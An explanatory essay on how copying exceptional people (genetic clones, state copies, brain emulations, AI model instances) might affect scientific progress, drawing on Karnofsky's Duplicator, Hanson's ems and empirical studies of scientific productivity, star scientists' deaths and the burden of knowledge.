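# Copying exceptional minds: what many copies of one creative person would do to progress

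## What would it mean to copy an exceptional mind?

Economists and writers on technology use the copying of people as a thought experiment about where progress comes from. If a machine could make a thousand copies of a gifted scientist, each with her memories, training and way of approaching a problem, research would no longer have to wait for such people to grow up and learn their trade. It might then go a thousand times faster, three times faster or hardly faster at all, depending on how much individuals matter to discovery, how soon extra researchers start repeating each other's work, and what research needs besides minds. Most of the literature is about human beings, but the same reasoning now appears in arguments about AI, because a trained AI model is software that its owner can already copy.

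Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the thought experiment its simplest form in *The Duplicator* (2021). He borrowed the machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, in which Calvin walks in and two identical Calvins walk out. Karnofsky's Duplicator works quickly and can copy a person's present state of mind or an earlier one. He could, for example, make a replica of himself as of January 1, 2015. The copies are normal people, unlike those in films, which tend to be evil or fall apart. The machine can make any number of copies, but each has a noticeable cost.

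The rule about earlier states matters for research because a physicist of sixty could work beside a copy of herself at thirty. The rule about cost also matters, because somebody has to think a copy is worth paying for. The machine copies only people, so a second Jennifer Doudna (one of Karnofsky's examples, who co-invented the gene-editing method CRISPR) would remember her laboratory in every detail but would not have one.

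### Genes, states and instances

The everyday word for all this is "cloning", but Mittwoch (2002), in *Clone*, a history of the term, concedes that there is no unequivocal answer to what a clone is. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, uses "cloning" to mean making individuals genetically identical to another, living or dead. Identical twins are the natural case. The Duplicator does something very different, and copying an AI model differs from both.

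| | Genes | Upbringing and training | Memories | Ready to do research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic clone of a person | The original's | Has to start again | None of the original's | After two or three decades, if at all |
| State copy of a person | The original's, if the copy has a body | The original's | The original's, up to the moment of copying | At once |
| Another instance of an AI model | None | The model's training | Whatever training left in the model | At once, within the model's abilities |

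A genetic clone of Doudna would be a baby who might grow up to prefer law to science. A state copy begins with the original's memories, skills and character, so it would know how yesterday's experiment went and could plan the next one this afternoon.

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers that its developers produce through long and expensive training. Running the file once gives one instance of the model, and running it on enough computers gives thousands. The numbers usually stay fixed while the model works, so one instance's findings are not available to the others unless somebody puts them in a file they can all read or trains the model again. An operator can also copy the text an instance is working from, along with the numbers, which gives something close to a state copy made in the middle of a task. An instance skips the years of schooling, as a state copy does, but it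 has no original person whose scientific record is evidence of its ability.

### The case of John von Neumann

The argument over John von Neumann gives some reason to doubt that a genetic clone would match the original's genius, even after thirty years. Von Neumann (1903–1957), who was born in Budapest, founded game theory and did major work in set theory, quantum mechanics, computing and the design of nuclear weapons. People who think that great talent is mostly inborn often cite him as an example.

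Scott Alexander's *Book Review: The Man From The Future* is an essay on Ananyo Bhattacharya's biography of John von Neumann. Alexander retells von Neumann's feats of memory and arithmetic, while allowing that some may be legend. He then tries to explain why so many brilliant physicists and mathematicians came out of Budapest at about the same time. His answer is that the more successful Jewish families of Eastern Europe moved there in the late nineteenth century, and the children inherited their parents' ability. Part of this explanation rests on a disputed claim about genetic differences between groups. Alexander lists the economist Daron Acemoglu among those who prefer a cultural and historical explanation.

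The same essay contains much of the evidence for the other side. Governesses taught von Neumann the major European languages at home. His father, a very rich lawyer, ran dinner as a seminar where his sons reported on their reading, sometimes in front of leading intellectuals. At the Fasori Gymnasium, his mathematics teacher, László Rátz, recommended a private tutor, Gábor Szegő, who later chaired the mathematics department at Stanford. Norman Macrae, an earlier biographer, believed Budapest was creating the best high schools in the world. Von Neumann's own explanation was also cultural. He thought Hungarian Jews of his generation felt deeply insecure and had to "produce the unusual or face extinction".

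We can't settle this from one life. Von Neumann's two brothers grew up in the same household and did not become mathematicians of his rank, so the household alone was not enough. But nobody knows what he would have done with a village school and no tutors.

The dispute matters less for copying, though, because a genetic clone is a poor way to copy von Neumann on either view. If the tutoring was essential, someone would have to provide it again, and the Budapest of 1910 no longer exists. If it hardly mattered, the clone would inherit the aptitude but none of the mathematical knowledge, and at twenty-five he would have different open problems to work on and different people to talk to, in a different world. He might do something wonderful, but we have no particular reason to expect him to do what von Neumann did, or anything on that scale. A state copy avoids this problem because it preserves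 the effects of both the genes and the tutoring, whatever their relative importance.

### From cloned genes to copied minds

The early proposals for copying exceptional minds were for genetic clones. The geneticist J.B.S. Haldane raised the idea in his paper for a London symposium, which appeared in the Ciba Foundation's *Man and His Future* (1963). He saw little social value in growing many people from one fertilized egg, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, presumably because nobody could know in advance how able those people would be. But he thought clones from "persons of attested ability" might raise human achievement dramatically.

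Haldane's argument for this had a good deal to do with upbringing. Exceptional people commonly have unhappy childhoods, he wrote, because parents, teachers and other children try to force them into the ordinary pattern. A great mathematician, poet or painter might therefore do best to spend the years from fifty-five onwards educating his or her own clones, who would then escape some of the original's frustrations. He expected most donors to be at least fifty, with athletes and dancers as the exceptions. He also expected mistakes. Some donors would turn out to have owed their success to accident. The clones of Arthur Rimbaud might show no bent for poetry at all and become "second-rate empire builders". (Rimbaud himself gave up verse at about twenty and later traded in Africa.)

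Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, returned to the subject in *Experimental Genetics and Human Evolution* (1966). Four years earlier, John Gurdon had reported growing adult frogs from the nuclei of tadpole intestinal cells, and Lederberg saw no particular obstacle to doing the same with mammals. *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics, quotes the central passage. If someone has identified a superior individual "(and presumably then genotype)", Lederberg asked, why not copy it directly instead of leaving the result to chance in sexual reproduction?

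The argument depends on the words in brackets, which Haldane's remark about Rimbaud puts in doubt. Lederberg was cautious about it. He told his readers not to mistake comment for advocacy, and he looked forward to clones partly as an experiment that would show "whether a second Einstein would outdo the first one". He also thought that clones might communicate more efficiently with each other in stressful occupations, an early suggestion that copies might be useful as a team.

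Cloning from an adult mammal arrived in 1996 with the birth of Dolly the sheep. According to the President's Council on Bioethics, her makers needed 277 reconstructed embryos to get one live lamb. Dolly had the genes of the ewe that supplied the cell, but nothing that the ewe had learned.

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson considered copying a person's brain rather than their genes. An "upload" is a computer model of one particular person's brain, and Hanson described how researchers might make one without understanding how thinking works. They would first identify the brain's small units (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) and learn how each one's state changes when signals reach it. They would then take a real brain apart, recording every unit, its state and its connections, and run the assembled model on a computer. If the model of each unit is good enough,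 the whole should respond to any input much as the original brain would have. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works, provided that she knows the language it is in.

Hanson granted that some people would doubt whether such a model felt anything. But it would have to act as if it did, and its behavior is enough for a question about research output. Once the brain is software, a technician can easily copy it by reading out the state of one upload and writing it into a second computer brain. The two minds start out identical and diverge as their experiences differ. The new one needs no childhood or professional training. Hanson was mostly interested in how this would affect wages and population. He now calls such a being an em, short for brain emulation, and Karnofsky calls it a digital person.

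Karnofsky uses the Duplicator, a thought experiment that leaves out the neuroscience, to look at copying separately from the other things that would be possible if minds were software, such as running them faster or resetting them. He thinks copying alone would be enough to accelerate economic growth.

### How far brain emulation has got

Nobody is close to being able to make an em. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed twenty years of work on brain emulation and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. The Allen Institute took part in the report, and its article about the findings, *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, describes the emulation of a human brain as "likely a few decades away".

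The obstacle is mostly measurement. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the report's summary sheet, identifies a shortage of good experimental data as a bigger obstacle than hardware or algorithms. Mapping which neurons connect to which, one part of the job, cost about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and may cost about $1 by 2030. Even at that price, mapping one human brain would cost on the order of $100 billion.

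A wiring diagram also falls short of Hanson's recipe, because it doesn't show how the units behave. For that, researchers need recordings of brains at work. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* (2025), the post announcing the report, counts a recording as "whole-brain" if it captures more than 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume at the same time. No experiment has yet done this in any animal while registering each firing of each neuron. According to the post, it is plausible that somebody will do so in the coming years for animals with fewer than a million neurons, though a human has about 86 billion. Hormones and other signalling chemicals are even harder to record, and in 1994 Hanson gave the hormonal regulation of emotion as an example of the kind of detail on which a not-quite-good-enough model would fail.

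The state copy of a person is hypothetical and will remain so for some time. We can study its economics now, because the economics depends on what copies would do, not on how the copies are made.

### Why one idea can repay many copies

Any number of people can use a proof, a vaccine recipe or a circuit design at once without leaving less for others. Economists call such goods nonrival. A loaf of bread is rival, because once one person eats it, nobody else can. Ideas remain nonrival even when patents or secrecy keep people from using them.

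Karnofsky illustrates the effect with a simplified economy in which two people together grow two units of food. Each has an idea that doubles a field's harvest. Both ideas work on both fields, so the pair end up with eight units. They would have only four if each idea worked only on its inventor's field.

Researchers are especially interesting to copy because one idea can benefit many people. A thousand copies of a fine surgeon can treat roughly a thousand times as many patients, which is well worth having, but each operation helps one patient. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a thousand copies of an engineer cost $1 million a year each, and that in the first year 999 of them find nothing and one finds an improvement worth $10 a year to each of a billion people. The copies have cost $1 billion, and the improvement is worth $10 billion a year for as long as people use it.

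The same property also limits what copies can add. Since everybody can use an idea once it exists, finding it a second time is worth nothing, so a thousand copies who all prove the same theorem contribute no more than one would.

### The idea production function

Economists put these considerations into an equation known as the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

*A* is the level of technology, which in practice means how much an economy can produce from a given amount of labour and equipment. The left-hand side, *dA/dt*, is how much that level rises per unit of time.

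*R* is research effort, best measured here in effective researchers, which means the headcount adjusted for ability and speed. If one woman does the work of twenty average researchers, each copy of her adds twenty to *R*. An em of her running at ten times human speed would add two hundred. The constant δ (delta) converts effort into progress.

The exponent λ (lambda), the duplication parameter, determines how much faster progress goes when more people work in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. At λ = ½, doubling the effort multiplies the pace by only about 1.4, and doubling the pace takes four times the effort. Values below 1 represent duplicated work, such as several people proving the same theorem at once, and other ways researchers interfere with each other's work.

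The difficulty parameter, β (beta), is less obvious, because existing knowledge pulls in two directions. It gives researchers better tools, and it also means that their predecessors have already had the easy ideas. The exponent 1−β is the net result of the two. Its meaning is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the growth rate of technology:

(dA/dt)/A = δ R^λ / A^β

If β is zero, a research force of fixed size keeps technology growing at a steady percentage rate forever. If β is above zero, the same force produces slower percentage growth as *A* rises. At β = 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that a given team can deliver. To hold growth steady, *R*^λ has to rise as fast as *A*^β, so research effort must grow at β/λ times the growth rate of technology. Karnofsky makes the same point in a footnote, writing that a growing population speeds up progress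 if it grows faster than new ideas get harder to find.

Suppose a country with a hundred effective researchers uses the Duplicator once and ends up with ten thousand. If λ = ½, this hundredfold increase in effort makes progress ten times faster at first. If β is above zero and no more copies are made, the growth rate then falls as technology advances.

The equation is crude in ways that matter here. It treats a hundred copies of one person the same as a hundred different people of equal ability, and it has no separate term for laboratories or the time experiments take. It also doesn't specify how many ordinary researchers an exceptional one is worth, which we have to decide before we can set *R*.

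## How much does progress depend on exceptional individuals?

The value of copying a scientist depends on how soon others would have made her discoveries. If a rival would have reached the same result a month later, she brought it forward by only a month, and her copies would mostly find things that other people were about to find anyway. If nobody else would have reached it for fifty years, a copy of her could be very valuable.

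A few scientists produce much of the research, and their colleagues' work suffers when they are gone, which suggests that individuals matter. But scientists often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, which suggests that most of them are replaceable.

### How unequal research output is

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted papers in an index of chemistry and contributions in a chronology of physics, and proposed a rule that now bears his name. If f(1) people have published one paper, the number who have published *n* papers is roughly

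f(n) = f(1) / n²

Under Lotka's law, a field with 1,000 people who have one paper each has another 250 with two, 111 with three and ten with ten. If nobody has more than a hundred papers, the field has about 1,635 authors and 5,190 papers. The 95 people with ten or more papers are 6 percent of the authors and wrote 45 percent of the papers.

Lotka's law describes how many papers researchers publish, which depends on more than their ability. A professor with forty staff can put her name on many papers. Early success also brings grants, and grants bring more success, which sociologists call cumulative advantage. A copy of the professor would not have her staff or grants, so we would like to know how much different researchers would produce with the same money and time.

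In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) estimated how productive individual researchers are. There is no good unit for measuring knowledge, so they inferred productivity from a survey that asked research-active professors at about 150 major American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. A researcher who expects to produce more with an extra dollar of funding should be willing to give up more salary for it. In the simplest example, a researcher turns X units of input into αX units of output and values each unit of output at *p*. One more unit of input is then worth *pα* to her, so dividing what she would pay for it by *p* gives her productivity, α. The full model treats money and time as separate inputs and allows researchers to want different things.

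The median professor would pay 10 cents for a dollar of funding, but professors varied widely. Within a broad field, the professor at the 90th percentile was estimated to be about 52 times as productive as the one at the 10th. Comparing professors within narrower fields and adjusting for other differences between them reduced the ratio to about 29. The same ratio for manufacturing firms is usually between 1.5 and 5. Taken at face value, the ratio of 29 implies that one copy of the professor at the 90th percentile would add about as much as 29 copies of the professor at the 10th, if each copy had the same money and hours.

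Productivity accounted for a little under half of the variation in output, and money, time and the way researchers combine them accounted for the rest. The distribution of productivity is also less extreme at the top than Lotka's law would suggest. Under that law, about half of the authors with at least ten papers have at least twenty. Bertolotti and colleagues estimate that only between an eighth and a quarter of the researchers above a high productivity threshold are also above twice that threshold. The measures are different, but some of the most prolific authors' lead may well come from money and staff.

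Bertolotti and colleagues then worked out what would happen if a planner moved guaranteed funding and administrative duties between the professors in each field so as to get the most output. Total output went up by about 160 percent, or 140 percent after a further adjustment for differences between types of researcher, with no increase in the total budget. To get the same gain with the present allocation, total budgets would have to grow by about 40 percent, or some $14 billion a year for American academic research. (Forty percent more money can produce so much more output partly because professors with more guaranteed funding spend less time writing grant applications.)

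These numbers deserve some suspicion because they come from professors' beliefs about their own productivity and their answers to hypothetical questions. A mediocre professor who was confident enough would appear exceptionally productive. The estimates do rise with publications and citations, which is reassuring. But Bertolotti and colleagues regard them as plausible upper bounds, and they don't separate a professor's ability from the advantages she has built up over her career.

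### What others lose when a scientist disappears

A scientist's sudden death comes close to an experiment on whether she was necessary, because we can see what happens without her. A long list of papers doesn't show that she was necessary, since someone else might have written them.

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) used measures such as funding, citations, patents and prizes to identify 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5 percent of the profession. Between 1979 and 2003, 112 of these stars died suddenly while still doing research, at an average age of 57. The study compared 5,267 of the 112 stars' coauthors with similar coauthors of stars who had not died. Because the deaths were unexpected, any later difference between the groups was probably due to them.

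The coauthors' output, weighted by journal standing, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The average star had 47 such coauthors, so their combined loss was roughly the full output of two to four people, in addition to the loss of the star's own future work.

The coauthors' output seems to have fallen because they lost the star's ideas. It fell by 12.2 percent among those whose topics overlapped most with the star's. Coauthors at the star's institution did no worse than those elsewhere, and the star's connections to the panels that award federal grants made no clear difference. Losing a heavily cited star did more harm than losing a less cited one, but the size of the star's grants didn't matter. Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out every kind of favouritism, such as influence over journal editors.

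Germany's losses were deliberate and much larger. A 1933 law removed anyone the Nazis considered politically unreliable or "non-Aryan" from public posts, and one Jewish grandparent was enough to make a person "non-Aryan". Onozuka (2012), in a Japanese summary of research by the economist Fabian Waldinger, reports that the universities dismissed 13 to 18 percent of their researchers in 1933 and 1934. Some departments lost more than half their scholars while others at the same university lost none, so Waldinger could compare them.

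*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of dismissing scientists with those of Allied bombing, which destroyed the facilities of some departments and spared others. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10 percent of its physical capital lowered output by only 0.05. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely output typically varies.) Dismissing stars did much more damage than dismissing other scientists. An earlier version of the paper (Waldinger, 2012) found that the bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but the effect of the dismissals was still there in 1980, when the data end, partly because the departments that lost scientists made weaker appointments afterwards.

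This is good evidence that a department can't easily replace excellent scientists. It is weaker evidence about science as a whole, because many of the dismissed researchers soon moved abroad and could go on working there, so other countries gained some of what Germany lost. According to a summary of the research on an LSE blog, science now relies much more on expensive equipment, so the comparison between scientists and buildings might give a different result today.

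The colleagues who kept their posts also did better than one might expect. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger found that the quality of a professor's coauthors affected the professor's own output, but the quality of the department did not. Department quality did matter a lot to doctoral students. This fits the American results, in which losing a star hurt people who worked on the same topic, whether or not they worked in the same place. A thousand copies of a star in one institute might help its graduate students a lot but its other professors rather little, unless those professors wrote papers with the copies.

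### Talent that never reached research

A field can also lose exceptional people before they produce anything. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) looked for such people among the 4,710 teenagers who took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each year, all contestants face the same six problems, worth 42 points in total, so researchers can use the scores to compare teenagers from very different countries before their careers diverge.

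Each extra point scored at the Olympiad was associated with 2.6 percent more papers and 4.3 percent more citations. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics departments. That ratio is based on very few people, since only about nine contestants (0.2 percent) won a Fields Medal. In an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal and Gaulé (2018) compared contestants who narrowly won an Olympiad medal with those who narrowly missed one and found no evidence that the medal itself helped, so doing well at eighteen seems to be a sign of ability and not merely a lucky start.

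Contestants from poor countries produced much less mathematics than contestants from rich countries with the same score. They wrote 34 percent fewer papers and received 56 percent fewer citations. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to take a doctorate in mathematics, a big difference given that only 22 percent of all contestants took one. Medallists from poorer countries were no more likely to be found in other academic fields or in visible industry jobs. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that if contestants from low- and middle-income countries had been as productive as those from rich ones, the whole group would have written 10 percent more papers and received 17 percent more citations.

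Some of the gap may have other causes. Contestants from poor countries may train harder for the Olympiad, so their scores would overstate their ability, or they may care less about mathematics and more about getting into a good university. The estimate also doesn't measure whether other mathematicians proved the missing theorems.

Grigori Perelman's career shows why it is hard to know how much progress depends on exceptional individuals. He had a perfect score at the 1982 International Mathematical Olympiad, and twenty years later he proved the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for about a century. Bruce Kleiner, a mathematician at Yale, said that the proof "could have happened 100 years from now, or never". If so, the world was lucky that Perelman stayed in mathematics. Yet he built on a method that Richard Hamilton had introduced in 1982, and other people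 were working on it too. Kleiner knew the proof as well as almost anyone, but he was still guessing about when, or whether, someone else would have found it.

### Discoveries that several people make

The classic reason to doubt that progress needs someone like Perelman is that more than one person has made many of the same discoveries. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both designed a telephone.

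Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention requires mental ability and a culture that already contains the necessary parts. Any large population has plenty of able people, so once the parts exist, somebody will combine them. On this view, someone else would have invented calculus if Newton had not, but even a thousand Newtons would not have invented it in the year 1200, because the mathematics he built on did not exist yet.

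A list of 148 cases leaves out everything that only one person found and everything that nobody found. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated this problem in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) with a thousand blindfolded pickers who each reach at random for one of a thousand ripe apples. About 264 of the apples will have two or more hands on them, 368 will have exactly one, and another 368 will stay on the tree. A historian who looked only at the 264 might wrongly conclude that every ripe apple was certain to be picked.

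Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, accepted most of the argument that discoveries are inevitable, but still thought genius mattered. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), he argued that several people normally make the same discovery independently, and that many discoveries seem to have only one discoverer because the others stopped when the first person published. He also studied the work of the greatest scientists, including the physicist Lord Kelvin. In some 400 of Kelvin's papers and addresses, Merton found at least 32 discoveries that other people also made. Duplicating these took 30 other scientists, some great and some merely good.

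Merton's genius is therefore someone who makes many discoveries that other people would have made one or two at a time, so it would take many people to replace her. In the idea production function, one Kelvin would count as a few dozen capable physicists. Copies of him would mostly make discoveries arrive earlier.

How much sooner a discovery is made can matter a great deal. The imaginary engineer's copies cost $1 billion and found an improvement worth $10 billion a year. If someone else would have found it later anyway, the copies are worth only the value of the head start. A head start of just over five weeks would cover their cost, and one of five years would be worth $50 billion.

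The first discoverer's lead over the next varies from nothing to decades. Lawyers for Bell and Gray went to the patent office with the telephone on the same day. Newton developed calculus about ten years before Leibniz, though he was slow to publish. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and most biologists ignored them until three botanists arrived at similar results in 1900. All three cases can appear on a list of multiple discoveries, but a copy of Bell would have brought the telephone almost no sooner, while a second Mendel working in 1866 might have advanced genetics by a generation if other biologists had paid attention to him.

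### What outsiders do when a star dies

Even a brilliant scientist can hold a field back if her presence discourages other people. The physicist Max Planck thought that new ideas win when their opponents die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea. Earlier research on the deaths of star scientists had followed only their coauthors, while this study covered more deaths and looked at everyone who published in the stars' subfields.

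Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin identified 452 elite life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. For each paper that a star had led in the last five years of life, they used an algorithm to find other papers with similar titles, abstracts and subject keywords, and treated each group as a subfield. They then compared these subfields with similar ones around stars who had not died, leaving out the stars' own papers.

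After a star died, the star's collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, which fits the losses among coauthors in the earlier research. Outsiders, who had never worked with the star, published 8.6 percent more. The two groups together published an estimated 5.2 percent more, but this estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Within five years, the outsiders' additional papers had made up for the collaborators' decline.

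The newcomers mostly came from other fields. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on more recent ideas. The growth came mainly from papers that did not cite the star, and it was concentrated among papers that later received many citations. This weakens the view that great scientists are irreplaceable. The loss clearly did some damage, since the collaborators never recovered, but other people moved the field forward in arguably better directions.

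Newcomers arrived mainly in fields that had lost an especially eminent star, and Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging such a person was enough to put them off. Stars do not seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on panels that judge federal grant applications, and another three edited journals. Powerful former collaborators could apparently keep newcomers out even after the star's death.

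The result still doesn't mean that the stars had been bad for science, because the comparison starts only when they die and leaves out the decades of work that made them eminent. The newcomers shifted their work toward the dead star's field, writing more papers there and fewer elsewhere, so their total output didn't rise.

### From losing one star to adding a thousand

If one living luminary puts outsiders off entering a field, a thousand copies of her might put off more. An outsider with a promising idea would expect a copy with all the original's skills to be working on the question already. Some outsiders would stay away, and the field would lose the newer ideas that have made outsiders' papers so successful. Whether the copies would come up with those ideas themselves depends partly on how differently they can think.

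The damage might be modest if the copies stayed in one field, because outsiders who avoid it would still work somewhere else. It would be worse if the copies moved into every neighbouring field too. But most of the deterrence may come from the first star, so the other 999 might add little to it. Whoever paid for the copies could also send many of them to work as outsiders in distant fields where nobody was in awe of the original.

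We can only speculate about what copies would add, because the studies of deaths and dismissals all measure the loss of people who were already at work. If a coauthor's output falls by 8 percent when a star dies, a second copy working alongside the star wouldn't necessarily raise it by 8 percent. The two would supply many of the same ideas, if ideas are what the coauthor gets from the star. The 8 percent could also understate the star's value, because it leaves out what she gave the field while she was alive. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang could think of no experiment that would measure that contribution.

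The closest thing to an experiment in adding talented people to a field came when the Soviet Union collapsed and many of its best mathematicians moved to the United States. Agarwal and Gaule cite research by the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran, who found that the newcomers displaced some American mathematicians. Universities had a limited number of positions, and newcomers as good as the best mathematicians already there could take them. Expanding research tends to bring in less able people. Copying a great mathematician would avoid that, but the copies would also displace other mathematicians unless somebody paid for more positions.

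## What could many copies do that one person cannot?

In the idea production function, copying a scientist has the same effect as hiring another scientist of equal ability. But a group of copies could do several things that an ordinary team can't, and some of these might matter more than the extra labor.

### The queue for one person's time

Karnofsky thinks much of today's economy revolves around people who are very hard to replace, such as Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. Such people get far more requests than they can meet, and many others spend their working lives saving them time or fitting around their schedules. With the Duplicator, copies of Pichai could work at every level of Google and make decisions as he would. Copies of the American president could meet any voter who wanted to, or study one issue in depth and report back. Copies of Doudna could try the ideas and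 experiments that she has no time for.

Doudna is the most convincing of Karnofsky's examples, because an experiment works equally well whichever copy of her runs it. People want to see the president partly because the president can do something about their problem, and a thousand copies can't all have the power to sign bills. Karnofsky also imagines copies of Beyoncé making as many albums as the market can support, but her fans have limited time to listen.

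Copies might also have to wait for the original's attention. If a hundred of them each brief her for half an hour a week, she'll spend fifty hours a week in briefings. They would save her much more time by acting on their own conclusions, so the time saved depends a lot on how far she can trust them.

### Training one copy and duplicating her

Copies of the same person could also do different things. Karnofsky suggests that some copies of Doudna might move into physics, chemistry and computer science, and work with those who stayed in biology. Copies of Beyoncé could specialise in different genres or try different ways of living. People would probably prefer at least one copy's music to the original's, and that copy could then be copied too.

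A biologist can't quickly become a physicist. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) points out that knowledge is harder to transfer than a machine, because every person is born knowing very little and learns slowly. As science advances, newcomers have more to learn before they can add anything, which Jones calls the burden of knowledge. They can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or they can learn a narrower subject, which forces them to work in teams. His example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and may have been the only person in the world who did.

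Jones found signs of both responses in American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields between patents, which Jones interprets as a 6 percent increase in specialisation per decade. Among people who first patented something between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at that first patent rose by about eight months per decade. (The ages are the weakest part of the evidence, because Jones could find birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and they weren't a random sample.)

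Inventors' average age at first patent was 29 in 31 of the 36 fields, even though drug patents had, on average, twice as many inventors as patents for amusement devices. Jones argues that people avoid a field that requires many more years of study for the same income, so fields with a lot to learn end up with narrower specialists rather than older ones. How much people learn depends on how much study is worth the time it takes from a single career, and copying would change how much is worthwhile.

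Suppose a laboratory wants a hundred copies of a biologist to work in physics, and retraining takes five years.

| How the laboratory gets 100 physicists | Person-years of study | Wait for the first 100 | Wait for 100 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy studies for herself | 500 | 5 years | 5 years |
| One copy studies, and the laboratory then duplicates her | 5 | 5 years | None |
| Ten copies study in different ways, and the laboratory duplicates the best | 50 | 5 years | None |

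Training one copy and duplicating her saves 495 person-years of study. If each student costs $200,000 a year, the laboratory saves $99 million. It doesn't get its first physicists any sooner, since somebody still has to spend five years learning physics, but it saves time whenever it wants more of them. Because the Duplicator can copy earlier states, the laboratory could keep making newly trained physicists long after the first one had retired, though they would have to catch up on the research done since their training.

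The plan with ten students costs more, but it protects the laboratory against a bad teacher or a bad year. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) suggests applying this idea on a much larger scale, by teaching thousands or even millions of copies of an em (a brain emulation) in different ways, testing them, and using the best performers as the starting point for the next generation.

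Copying someone could also justify training that wouldn't be worth the cost for one person. Suppose an extra year of study costs $200,000 and makes a researcher's work worth $5,000 a year more for the next 25 years. The gain is $125,000, so the year isn't worth the money. If the laboratory makes a hundred copies of her after that year, the same study is worth $12.5 million. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this point about AI in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). A company could spread the cost of training over thousands of copies, and so afford to give each one the equivalent of a doctorate in every relevant field.

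The length of a human life limits how broad an education can be. In Jones's model, an education costs (*bD*)^ε, where *b* is the breadth of what someone learns, *D* is the depth of knowledge in the field, and ε (epsilon) is a positive number. If *n* copies share that cost, the cost per copy is divided by *n*. If ε were 2, a hundred copies could each master a field ten times as broad at the same cost per copy. But the total cost would be a hundred times higher, so if study time rose in proportion, a five-year university education would take five hundred years.

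Copying also would not increase how much any one mind could learn. At the San Francisco Fed's event *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones quoted Einstein's remark that "the assimilative power of the human intellect is and remains strictly limited". If one copy of Doudna learned physics, the others would not automatically gain that knowledge, and the biologists among them would have to work with her as Hoff worked with Faggin.

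Jones also described research by Hill and colleagues, which found that the further scientists moved from their earlier work, the less likely their new papers were to have a large impact. This penalty was bigger in the 2010s than in the 1970s. That is discouraging for Doudna's copies in physics, but most of the scientists in the data presumably hadn't spent five years retraining first, because few people can.

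Some people doubt that the burden of knowledge is the reason research has become less productive. The essay *against the burden of knowledge* raises the possibility that scientific institutions are wasting the extra resources they receive. If so, a laboratory would still save years of training by copying a trained scientist, but her copies would work in the same wasteful institutions.

### Copies for an afternoon

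Temporary copies only make sense if they are digital, because a copy from the Duplicator has a body and will still need somewhere to live when the job is over. Karnofsky (2021), in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, suggests that digital copies could finish a task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life, running very slowly to save money. If the cost of running a digital copy is proportional to its speed, a thousand retired copies at a thousandth of working speed would cost as much as one working copy. Karnofsky thinks this might make some people comfortable with copying themselves for a short job. A mathematician could have hundreds of copies try different approaches to a problem, then make many copies of the most successful one.

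Being able to change speed would also help with planning. Karnofsky takes an example from Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which managers speed up or slow down teams so that every part of a project is ready just when the next team needs it. Complicated plans that a single delay would normally ruin would then become practical. (Whether one fast researcher is worth more than several slow ones is another matter.)

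Shulman describes a harsher version. People work much better at some times than at others, depending on whether they are tired, distracted or bored, and they do no work while asleep. An operator could save an em's state regularly and find the one in which it worked best. For each short task, the operator would start a copy from that state and delete it when the task was done. For a longer job, one copy would first learn the background, and the operator would then save its state and start new copies from it to do the separate pieces. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity several times over for tasks that take less than about an hour. It would mean deleting huge numbers of short-lived ems, and the ems would have to be willing to accept that.

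Short-lived copies would suit research that divides easily into short tasks, such as checking a long proof or reading a thousand papers. Developing a theory is harder to divide this way, because a scientist may spend months getting a sense of which approaches are hopeless, and much of that is never written down. A copy that works for an hour and disappears loses whatever sense it gained. Saving the state of one copy as the project advances would preserve what that copy learned, but not what the others learned.

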